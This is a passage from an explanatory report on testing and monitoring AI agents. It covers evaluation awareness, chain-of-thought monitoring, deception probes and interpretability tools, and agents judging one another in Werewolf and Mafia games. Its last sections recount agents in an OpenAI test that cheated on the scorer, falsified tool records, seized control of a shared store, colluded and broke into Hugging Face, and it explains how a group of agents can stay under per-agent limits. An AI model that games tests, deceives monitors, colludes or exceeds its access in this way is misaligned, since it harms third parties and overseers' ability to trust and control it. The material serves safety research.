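It takes far fewer runs to show that an agent can do harm than to show that it is safe, because one harmful run is enough. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single counterexample under realistic conditions is often enough to demonstrate a weakness.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the company runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent's behaviour depends only on the scenario, it has 30 independent tests instead of 300. It can then rule out only rates above 9.5%.

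Broad audits have the opposite problem, because they may run each scenario too few times. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models on 181 scenarios and ran each one twice per model, with a different auditor each time. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs of a scenario, the chance of seeing this in at least one of two runs is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. Petri 3.0 therefore works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which tests a single chosen behaviour in more depth.

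The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when a customer has more than $10,000 in her account, and none of the invented customers has that much. Even 300,000 clean runs would give the company no information about how the agent treats customers who do. But a test suite full of temptations can make an agent look worse than it is in ordinary use. *Petri 2.0* warns that its scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios the testers include.

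### Agents that recognise a test

Even if the tests match deployment in every way the company can think of, the agent may still recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, passing will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests.

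It is difficult to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Testers can count mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning, but it may recognise one without writing this down. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of published findings, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested about 30% more than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mostly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. An analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that it considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

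That figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To see roughly how it could affect the bound, suppose an agent recognises 29% of 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 213 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in deployment, and they rule out rates above 1.4% instead of 1%. This loss would be small if the agent recognised tests at random, but the tests the company needs most are those that offer the agent an obvious opportunity to do serious harm, and it is more likely to recognise these.

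Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found signs that a model can mistake real use for a test. When they showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real conversations and asked which was the test, it tended to choose the one with a harmful request. It also sometimes confidently labelled ordinary coding sessions by the same model as tests. Evaluation awareness can therefore make an agent behave worse as well as better, because an agent that mistakes deployment for a test may do real damage while believing that nothing is real.

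### Making tests realistic

*Petri 2.0* distinguishes two kinds of clue that an agent is being tested. Some come from the environment, such as a simulated tool that gives inconsistent results, and testers can generally remove these. Others come from the task itself. To find out whether an agent will steal, a tester has to give it something to steal, and an unguarded password may look suspicious even in a realistic office.

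Anthropic rewrote many of Petri's scenarios and added a classifier that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, the changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. This figure covers only awareness expressed in a model's output, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much unexpressed awareness fell.

The new scenarios made opportunities for harm less conspicuous by introducing them later and surrounding them with routine material, but some models never noticed them. A low rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model had not noticed the opportunities, just as one model rarely found the crucial messages in Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox.

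Kissane and colleagues measured realism more directly. They showed a judge model a test transcript and a real one, and asked which was the test. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would be wrong half the time. With ordinary Petri tests of cheating on coding tasks, it was wrong only 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the judge's error rate rose to 32.8%.

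Greater realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. That is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests, but it concerns one model and one kind of misconduct, and Kissane and colleagues call it only a preliminary step. The real materials also did less to fool the judge when the stakes were high. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge was almost never fooled, even when the auditor had those materials. A more detailed scenario fooled the judge 15.0% of the time, and adding the materials raised that only to 19.3%.

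Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on to Petri 3.0 that tests Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI inside its normal harness, with the product's own instructions and tools. The auditor intercepts most tool calls and makes up the results, so the agent can't damage anything real but may notice an odd result. This is a better test of a deployed coding agent than running the bare model. The comparison company would have to build something similar for its switching agent, including simulated phone providers that respond as real ones do.

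### When the agent belongs to someone else

The phone provider can't run a stranger's agent 300 times or clear its memory between runs. But the provider or a marketplace can still learn something about the agent from small trials, simulations and other people's audits.

A marketplace could limit an unfamiliar agent to small orders at first. Twenty honest orders would rule out a fraud rate above about 14%, but only for orders of that size, and a thief gives up little by behaving well on those. The marketplace would learn more from a trial with something worth stealing, as long as it could reverse the loss. For example, it could accept an order for a $900 phone, tell the account's owner, and wait two days before shipping it.

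The phone provider could also build a practice copy of its website, with invented customers and automated staff, and invite operators to send their agents there. On one page, it could plant an instruction to transfer a number to a different account, and see which agents obey. This would help honest operators find agents that are easy to hijack. It would be much less useful against a thief, because he can stay away or send a different agent than the one he plans to use.

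A woman choosing a commercial switching agent is in a better position because she can test it herself, using invented bills and a simulated provider, before giving it access to her mailbox. Her test would cover only that version of the product with her instructions, and a thief could give the same product different instructions.

With published audits, each counterparty doesn't have to do all this testing alone. In 2025, Anthropic published an audit of OpenAI's models. Anthropic was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage by any of them, but had some concern about misuse and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) in every model except o3. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, which is one reason for a neutral organisation to run the tests. Anthropic cites neutrality as a reason for handing the auditing tool Petri to Meridian Labs.

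An audit of a model doesn't cover everything in an agent built on it. The operator adds a harness, tools, memory and instructions, and can fine-tune an open-weight model after the audit. A reader of the audit therefore needs to know which version the auditors tested, in what harness and how many times, and how often their methods misclassify harmless models as harmful.

Even a thorough audit of the exact agent wouldn't protect the woman from a thief who uses it with her stolen login, because the agent may treat the transfer as a routine task.

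## Reading an agent's reasoning and internal activity

An agent's written reasoning and its model's internal activity can show why it chose an action, but few people can examine them. The developer can, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. An operator who rents a model from its developer gets only the text the developer chooses to return. The phone provider gets neither, and it couldn't trust reasoning submitted with the form, because a thief could have made it up.

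Nearly all prominent agents use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these companies have to do most of the work of reading agents' reasoning and internal activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all tool use in its public deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour.

### Written reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought before they act. This text can reveal more than the final answer, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. During reinforcement learning, developers typically reward the result and don't grade the reasoning, so a model has less pressure to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning. Models have written "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their reasoning. An operator who read the second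 sentence would know immediately that an outsider had hijacked the agent.

On hard tasks, a model has to write down some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and can return to an earlier layer only as text that the model has written and reads again, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through that text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable.

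Reasoning that shows no harmful intent is better evidence against a long, complicated scheme than against a simple bad choice. An agent planning to steal a phone number through several websites would probably have to write down parts of the scheme. An agent that switches customers between service plans could favour the one that pays commission without writing anything about money. Even on a hard task, the harmful part of the reasoning may be missing from the text. An operator can check whether the text affects the agent's actions by editing it and running the agent again. If the action rarely changes, the written reasons probably had little influence on it.

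Training can also change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reasoning that has less to do with its choices. Rewarding only the answers can have a similar effect, because the same model writes both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that don't match what the developer wants as another cause. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking how legible a model's reasoning is and how much of it appears in the text. It advises developers not to train on these scores, since a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

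OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. A model's design also affects how well it can be monitored. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried about Astra's reported use of "looped" Transformers. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

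### How a linear probe works

Developers can use a probe to look for deception in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. They can build a simple probe in five steps.

1. Collect examples in which the model is honest and examples in which it is deceptive, for instance by instructing it each way.
2. Record the activations at one layer and average them over each answer. Each answer is now a list of numbers, $h$.
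3. Find a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the difference between their averages, $d = \bar{h}_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$.
4. Score each new answer by how far its activations lie along that direction: $s(h) = \dfrac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$.
5. Score a set of harmless answers and choose a threshold that only 1% of them exceed.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for deceptive answers and (1, 1) for honest ones. Then $d$ is (2, 0), and a new answer with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2.8. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but scoring an answer takes so little compute that it can be done at every step of an agent's run.

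The method finds whatever differs between the two groups of examples. If the deceptive answers were also longer or ruder, the probe might detect length or rudeness instead of deception.

### Results on wider sets of lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe classifies an answer by its average score across tokens (words or parts of words), but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive answers caught in a set of role-playing scenarios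 fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of the harmless answers.

Other kinds of lie are harder to detect. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it demonstrably can answer. On that dataset, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

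A detector can also score well on this dataset just by flagging denials of knowledge. These made up 125 of Llama's 139 lies, so a rule that flags every denial would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Lies are harder to detect when honest answers use the same words. Llama wrote "I do not know the answer." 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. Al Zami and colleagues built a probe for such cases by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. It separated the lies from the identical honest answers on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

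Cooney and colleagues tested models that they had trained to lie. One treats its user as a woman when translating into French, which affects the grammar, but denies knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe scored a median of 0.85 on lies that the researchers had prompted, but only 0.52 on the trained lies. A probe that reads the activations after the model is asked "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers, to verify that the models were really lying, had removed any run in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

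More varied training data may make probes less fragile. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames the fragility on narrow data and reports an AUROC of about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles after adding varied styles to the training data. Lies differ in more than style, though, so this result doesn't show that a probe will recognise an unfamiliar kind of lie. When Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied training set, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

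A perfect lie detector could still miss a harmful goal. Cooney and colleagues think a developer could probably train a model that has such a goal but isn't aware of it. If asked, the model would honestly deny having the goal.

### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only the property it was built to detect. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, so an investigator could ask it what the agent is trying to do. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B, on about a million examples. The answers are often hard to use as evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check.

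In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe a language model's activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that training rewards both models for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Investigators don't have to suggest a goal first, so a description could mention one they hadn't suspected.

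But a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by giving a monitoring model an explanation and several accounts of what the activation contained. The true account won all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations, but only 56% to 64% when they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one to four false claims. Longer training doesn't solve this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but included more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by changing the method. They also found that extended training could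 hurt performance on some auditing tasks, including catching a model that had silently made something up.

If one of these descriptions mentions that a switching agent wants commission, the company should treat it as a lead and test it by changing the commission.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for words that a model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever writes them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

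$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual method for choosing its next word gives a ranked list of words.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario. Before the model had written anything, the lens's word list included "leverage" as the model read about an executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read that he planned to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these from the model's activations, the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.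 This is stronger evidence than the word list alone because it shows that what the lens found affected the model's behaviour.

The lens also revealed traces of a goal learned in training. In the model that four teams had audited for a hidden objective, it showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a version without the objective. But the two words were mixed in with ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and the researchers already knew what to look for.

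In another experiment, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks produced the words "fraud" and "secretly" when asked for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers. An earlier version trained only on documents about cheating had already produced these words. The training that taught the models to cheat made the words more frequent, but their presence alone doesn't show that a model has learned to cheat.

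Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and that it may miss harmful behaviour that has become automatic with practice.

### False alarms over a long run

A false positive rate of 1% for a single answer becomes much higher over a long run. Suppose a monitor checks each of an agent's 200 steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

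$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

An operator who stopped the agent at the first alarm would interrupt 87% of harmless runs. To reduce this to 1%, the operator would need a monitor that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless step in 20,000. Measuring such a low rate accurately would require far more than 20,000 harmless steps.

Another option is to act only after several alarms, such as six. A harmless run would produce two on average, and the chance of six or more is about 1.6%. But an agent can steal a phone number in one step, and this rule could miss it. Averaging the scores over the whole run has the same weakness, since 199 ordinary steps would hide a single alarming step.

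In practice, a monitor's false alarms tend to come in groups. An agent that sorts scam emails all day may set off the monitor at nearly every step, while one that updates a spreadsheet may never do so. The share of harmless runs with an alarm would then be below 87%, but the operator of the email-sorting agent would get too many alarms for them to be useful. Operators therefore need to measure false alarms over whole runs of the kind of work their agents do. A threshold set on ordinary chatbot answers may not give the same false-alarm rate on an agent's tool calls.

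### Deception without a harmful goal

Even if a monitor correctly finds that an agent's model represents deception, the agent may be harmless.

| What the agent is doing | Does its model represent deception? | Is its goal harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a novel narrated by a con man | Probably | No |
| Bluffing in a card game | Probably | No, because the other players accept bluffing |
| Warning its user about a fake invoice | Probably | No |
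| Moving a stolen phone number after a thief calls the transfer routine | Perhaps not | Yes |

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied a case close to the novelist's. They had three models answer factual questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a wizard from *Harry Potter*, and tested whether probes could separate these answers from true ones. At first, only the false answers followed instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same character's instructions.

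In a separate test, the true answer broke a formatting rule. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, but could choose only between "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for telling true answers from false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same character's instructions | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's, trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
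| Cooney's, which asks "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski's, trained to ignore instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes seem to have tracked whether the model followed its instructions more than whether its answer was true. *Rift* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own experiment, where every lie came from a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game". A probe trained on those examples may recognise fiction rather than lying.

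von Klinski's probe is much better at detecting falsehoods, but it would be worse for judging the novelist's agent. The researchers deliberately count a character's false statement as a lie if the model's usual assistant persona would disagree with it, since a user could be misled either way. A probe that applies this definition perfectly would flag the con man's lies throughout the novel.

The Jacobian lens might help to identify fiction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in the lens's output just before its replies, but they didn't when it answered as itself. An operator still couldn't dismiss an alarm just because "fictional" ranked highly, since an agent may treat real people as part of an exercise. AISI could not rule this out in its 122 runs.

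The lens also doesn't show whose deception a word refers to. As Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, the lens's list of words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", apparently because the model had recognised the trick. But in its reply, the model ignored the results and reported research progress it had invented. Someone who saw only the list couldn't tell whether "fake" referred to the auditor's results or the model's own reply.

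An operator can learn more by adding a probe to a controlled test, such as the one that hid the commission from the switching agent. Suppose the agent recommends the more expensive plan in the same words each time, but the probe's deception score rises whenever the commission is visible. The wording can't explain the difference, so the company would have a reason to investigate whether the commission influences the agent's choices.

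The operator should check where the novelist's agent sends the con man's words. A letter asking a pensioner for her savings is harmless in a manuscript, but the probe may give it the same score if the agent emails it to a real pensioner.

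## Recognising harmful agents among other agents

If an agent helping a novelist write a con man's letter emails it to a real pensioner, the first reader may be another agent that sorts her mail. That agent can't examine the sender's reasoning or activations, so it has to judge from the letter and any warnings or reassurances from other agents, some of which may be dishonest. Someone who oversees many agents has more evidence, but may still miss harm done by a group if each member's conduct looks acceptable.

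### Spotting lies in Werewolf

To study how agents judge one another, researchers often use party games in which a few players secretly work against the rest. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves and six players on the village side, including a seer and a doctor. Every night, the werewolves chose a victim, the seer could learn one player's role, and the doctor could protect one player. By day, everyone debated and voted on whom to expel. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was.

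The published summary reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. It puts the players' precision at detecting deception at 71% to 73%, and their accuracy at only 52%. Precision is the share of flagged statements that really were deceptive, while accuracy is the share of all judgements that were right. The paper's own counts show how the two can differ:

| | Speaker called it deceptive | Speaker called it honest |
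|---|---|---|
| Listener flagged it | 702 | 213 |
| Listener did not flag it | 526 | 270 |

$$\text{precision} = \frac{702}{702+213} \approx 77\% \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{702+270}{1711} \approx 57\%$$

The 526 missed lies lower the accuracy but do not affect the precision. Both results are about five points above the published ones, so the paper must contain an error.

Even the precision is less impressive than it looks, because 72% of the judged statements were deceptive by the speakers' own account. A listener who flagged statements at random would also have had a precision of about 72%, and one who flagged every statement would have had an accuracy of 72%, higher than the players' accuracy.

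The 31% figure is also doubtful. The summary refers to 7,320 statements, but the results section analyses 324. In those, the werewolves labelled 56 of their own 74 statements deceptive (76%), and ordinary villagers labelled 107 of their 150 deceptive (71%), which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to hedging and cautious omissions. Because deception was almost as common among villagers, detecting it does little to identify a werewolf. Werewolves made 23% of the statements and drew about 25% of the flags. The harmless doctor attracted more suspicion than any other role. Werewolves won 70 games and villagers won 10.

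### Comparing AI players with people

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used the game Mafia to test whether language models hide their roles better than people do. They had GPT-4o play 35 games, each with two mafia members among ten players. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and named the two players it suspected. It did the same for 28 games between people.

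| Transcripts | Named at least one correctly | By chance | Named both correctly | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o players | 52.3% | 37.8% | 8.1% | 2.2% |
| Human players | 58.6% | 40.3% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The detector beat chance on both sets but did worse on the AI games, so Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people. The evidence is weak. The percentages come from 111 and 87 partial transcripts, because the detector read each game several times, stopping at the end of a later day each time. Even if those readings were independent, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance. On the fourth day the order reversed, with 78% for the AI games and 62.5% for the human ones, although only nine AI games and eight human games lasted that long.

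GPT-4o also wrote much longer messages than the people did, averaging 110 words to their six, so the detector may have been reacting to the style of the transcripts as well as the skill of the liars. Still, a model reading only the conversation missed both culprits in nearly half of the AI transcripts, even though it was told there were exactly two.

### Trusting the accuser

Other agents may also warn an agent on the web that somebody is dangerous. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how such warnings change a model's beliefs. They collected 1,224 messages from Werewolf games in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright, and showed these to 40 open-weight models playing villagers. Before reading a message, each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). Afterwards,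 it used a similar scale to report how far its beliefs had moved.

A direct accusation from a villager moved the models' belief about the accused by 0.98 towards "wolf". An accusation from a wolf moved it by 0.74, although wolves often have a reason to accuse the innocent. In both cases, the models also came to see the accuser as more innocent. When a model already trusted the accuser, accusations from villagers (0.94) and wolves (0.96) had nearly the same effect.

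The mistake in that last result was trusting the wolf. A model that believes the accuser is a villager has no reason to discount the accusation. A harmful agent could exploit this by behaving well until others trust it and then accusing an honest agent.

Distrust gave the larger models some protection. When a wolf they already distrusted accused somebody, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.47). The smallest models still became more suspicious of the accused. The study included no closed models such as GPT or Claude, which may behave differently. Yang and colleagues also reminded each model of its earlier rating before asking for the change, which may have influenced the answer.

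A persuasive agent can do more damage to a group than it could with its vote alone. Suppose five agents vote on whether an unfamiliar seller is honest, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right 94% of the time. If a harmful agent replaces one of them and always votes the wrong way, at least three of the other four have to be right, and the group's accuracy falls by 12 percentage points to 82%. If the harmful agent's arguments also reduce the others' accuracy from 80% to 65%, the group's accuracy falls by another 26 points to 56%.

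The agents could limit this by recording their judgements before they read one another's arguments. But they would then lose the benefit of genuine warnings, such as the one Doug gave Mira in *Agents of Chaos*.

### From the game to the open web

These games give honest players several advantages they wouldn't have on the web. Players know that there are traitors and how many. Everyone sees the same public debate, and each player has one identity, so nobody can run a Sybil attack. A player who makes a false accusation also stays in the game afterwards, so the others can take it into account when judging that player.

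The proportion of harmful agents matters most. Of the statements that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, listeners flagged those by werewolves about 1.1 times as often as those by anyone else. If one in 1,000 agents on the web is harmful, a flag that weak would raise the probability that a particular agent is harmful from 0.1% to only 0.11%.

In other ways the games are harder than real life. Players have little evidence except talk and votes, whereas a phone provider can send a text message to the account holder. The results are therefore a reason not to let agents judge strangers by conversation alone, but they don't show how well agents would do if they could check facts.

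The games also assume that anyone who recognises a traitor will want to stop it, but in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents recognised that an attack was wrong and joined it anyway.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and the internet. Most of those later involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

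Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a store of software packages that all the agents shared, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board.

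OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents shared ways to cheat, divided up work and appointed owners for shared tools. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day, after it found a way to extract private data from the company's servers, hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

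In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". So an agent can recognise wrongdoing by its peers and still take part without reporting it.

### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's report also describes them as trying to find solutions online. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

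Their explanation fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

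One leading agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test itself. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of time.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies by their reviewers, but they aren't confident that they would have caught any.

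The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. At least 96 of them contained tool records that the agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

### How the companies traced it

OpenAI's staff saw the agents communicating two weeks before the attack.

| Date | Event |
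|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an earlier message board used by agents on the same test. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the software store. OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of it, and replaces it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th. |
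| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads to a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and contacts the company. |

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those passwords because of the attack. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records, along with an outside storage account that OpenAI had traced to the agents. Each company had part of the evidence, and by comparing it they connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. This would have been much harder if the operator had been a criminal who did not want to be found.

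Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as missed or not acted on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. The responders had recognised that agents were communicating without permission, but not what a large group of such agents might do.

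Monitoring individual agents might still have stopped much of the attack. OpenAI had not used the automated reviewer it offers with Codex in the original tests, but later found in preliminary tests that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. These were OpenAI's own experiments on a known attack, so they probably overstate how well the reviewer would do on a new one.

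### Looking for suspects in the pattern of messages

An overseer who can see a group's messages can draw them as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each message. A program can then look for agents whose messages or connections are unusual. G-Safeguard, a system from 2025, uses a trained neural network to find suspicious agents in such a graph, then restricts their links to the other agents.

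A graph of who assigned work to whom on OpenAI's message board would have revealed the leaders. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. But an agent managing an honest software project would have a similar position in its own graph, so an overseer still has to read the messages to learn what an agent is using its influence for.

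Looking for outliers also works only while most agents behave well. At the height of the attack, an agent that kept to its assigned task would have been the outlier. The overseer could avoid this problem by comparing the group's behaviour with that of other groups doing the same job, or with how the group behaved on the first day.

A detector trained on earlier attacks would also have had to keep up with rapid changes in the agents' behaviour. In about four days, the agents developed personal mailboxes, a file-sharing system, and rules for vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures were meant to help rule-breaking agents trust one another's instructions.

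The overseer also needs access to the messages. OpenAI owned the store that held the board and could recover most of the conversation, which was in abbreviated but readable English. Nobody has similar access to the whole web. Reid and colleagues also warn of steganographic coordination, in which agents hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. A graph would still show that those agents were in contact, but reading their messages might reveal nothing.

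### Seven hundred agents under the limit

Even without any messages, a group can avoid rules that apply to one agent at a time. Suppose a website blocks any visitor that enters more than 10 wrong passwords in a day. If 700 agents try five each, every agent stays at half the limit, but together they make

$$700 \times 5 = 3{,}500$$

attempts. Whether the site notices depends on what it counts.

If agents make 3,500 wrong password guesses on one customer's account, counting wrong passwords by account reveals the attack immediately. The agents can avoid that by trying one password on each of 3,500 accounts, but the site's daily total would still rise. If the site normally records about 2,000 wrong passwords a day, give or take 100, then 5,500 is far outside the usual range. The total doesn't show which wrong passwords came from the agents and which from forgetful customers, but the site could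 ask everyone for a second proof of identity until the attack ends.

The agents could also divide themselves among 700 websites. Each site would then receive only five wrong passwords, which is not unusual, and only sites that pooled their records could detect the attack. Pooling reduces honest customers' privacy, because it lets companies combine information about where those customers have accounts.

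### Collusion and goals that belong to a group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It also discusses goals that appear only at the group level. OpenAI's agents clearly colluded, but it's less clear that the group had a goal of its own.

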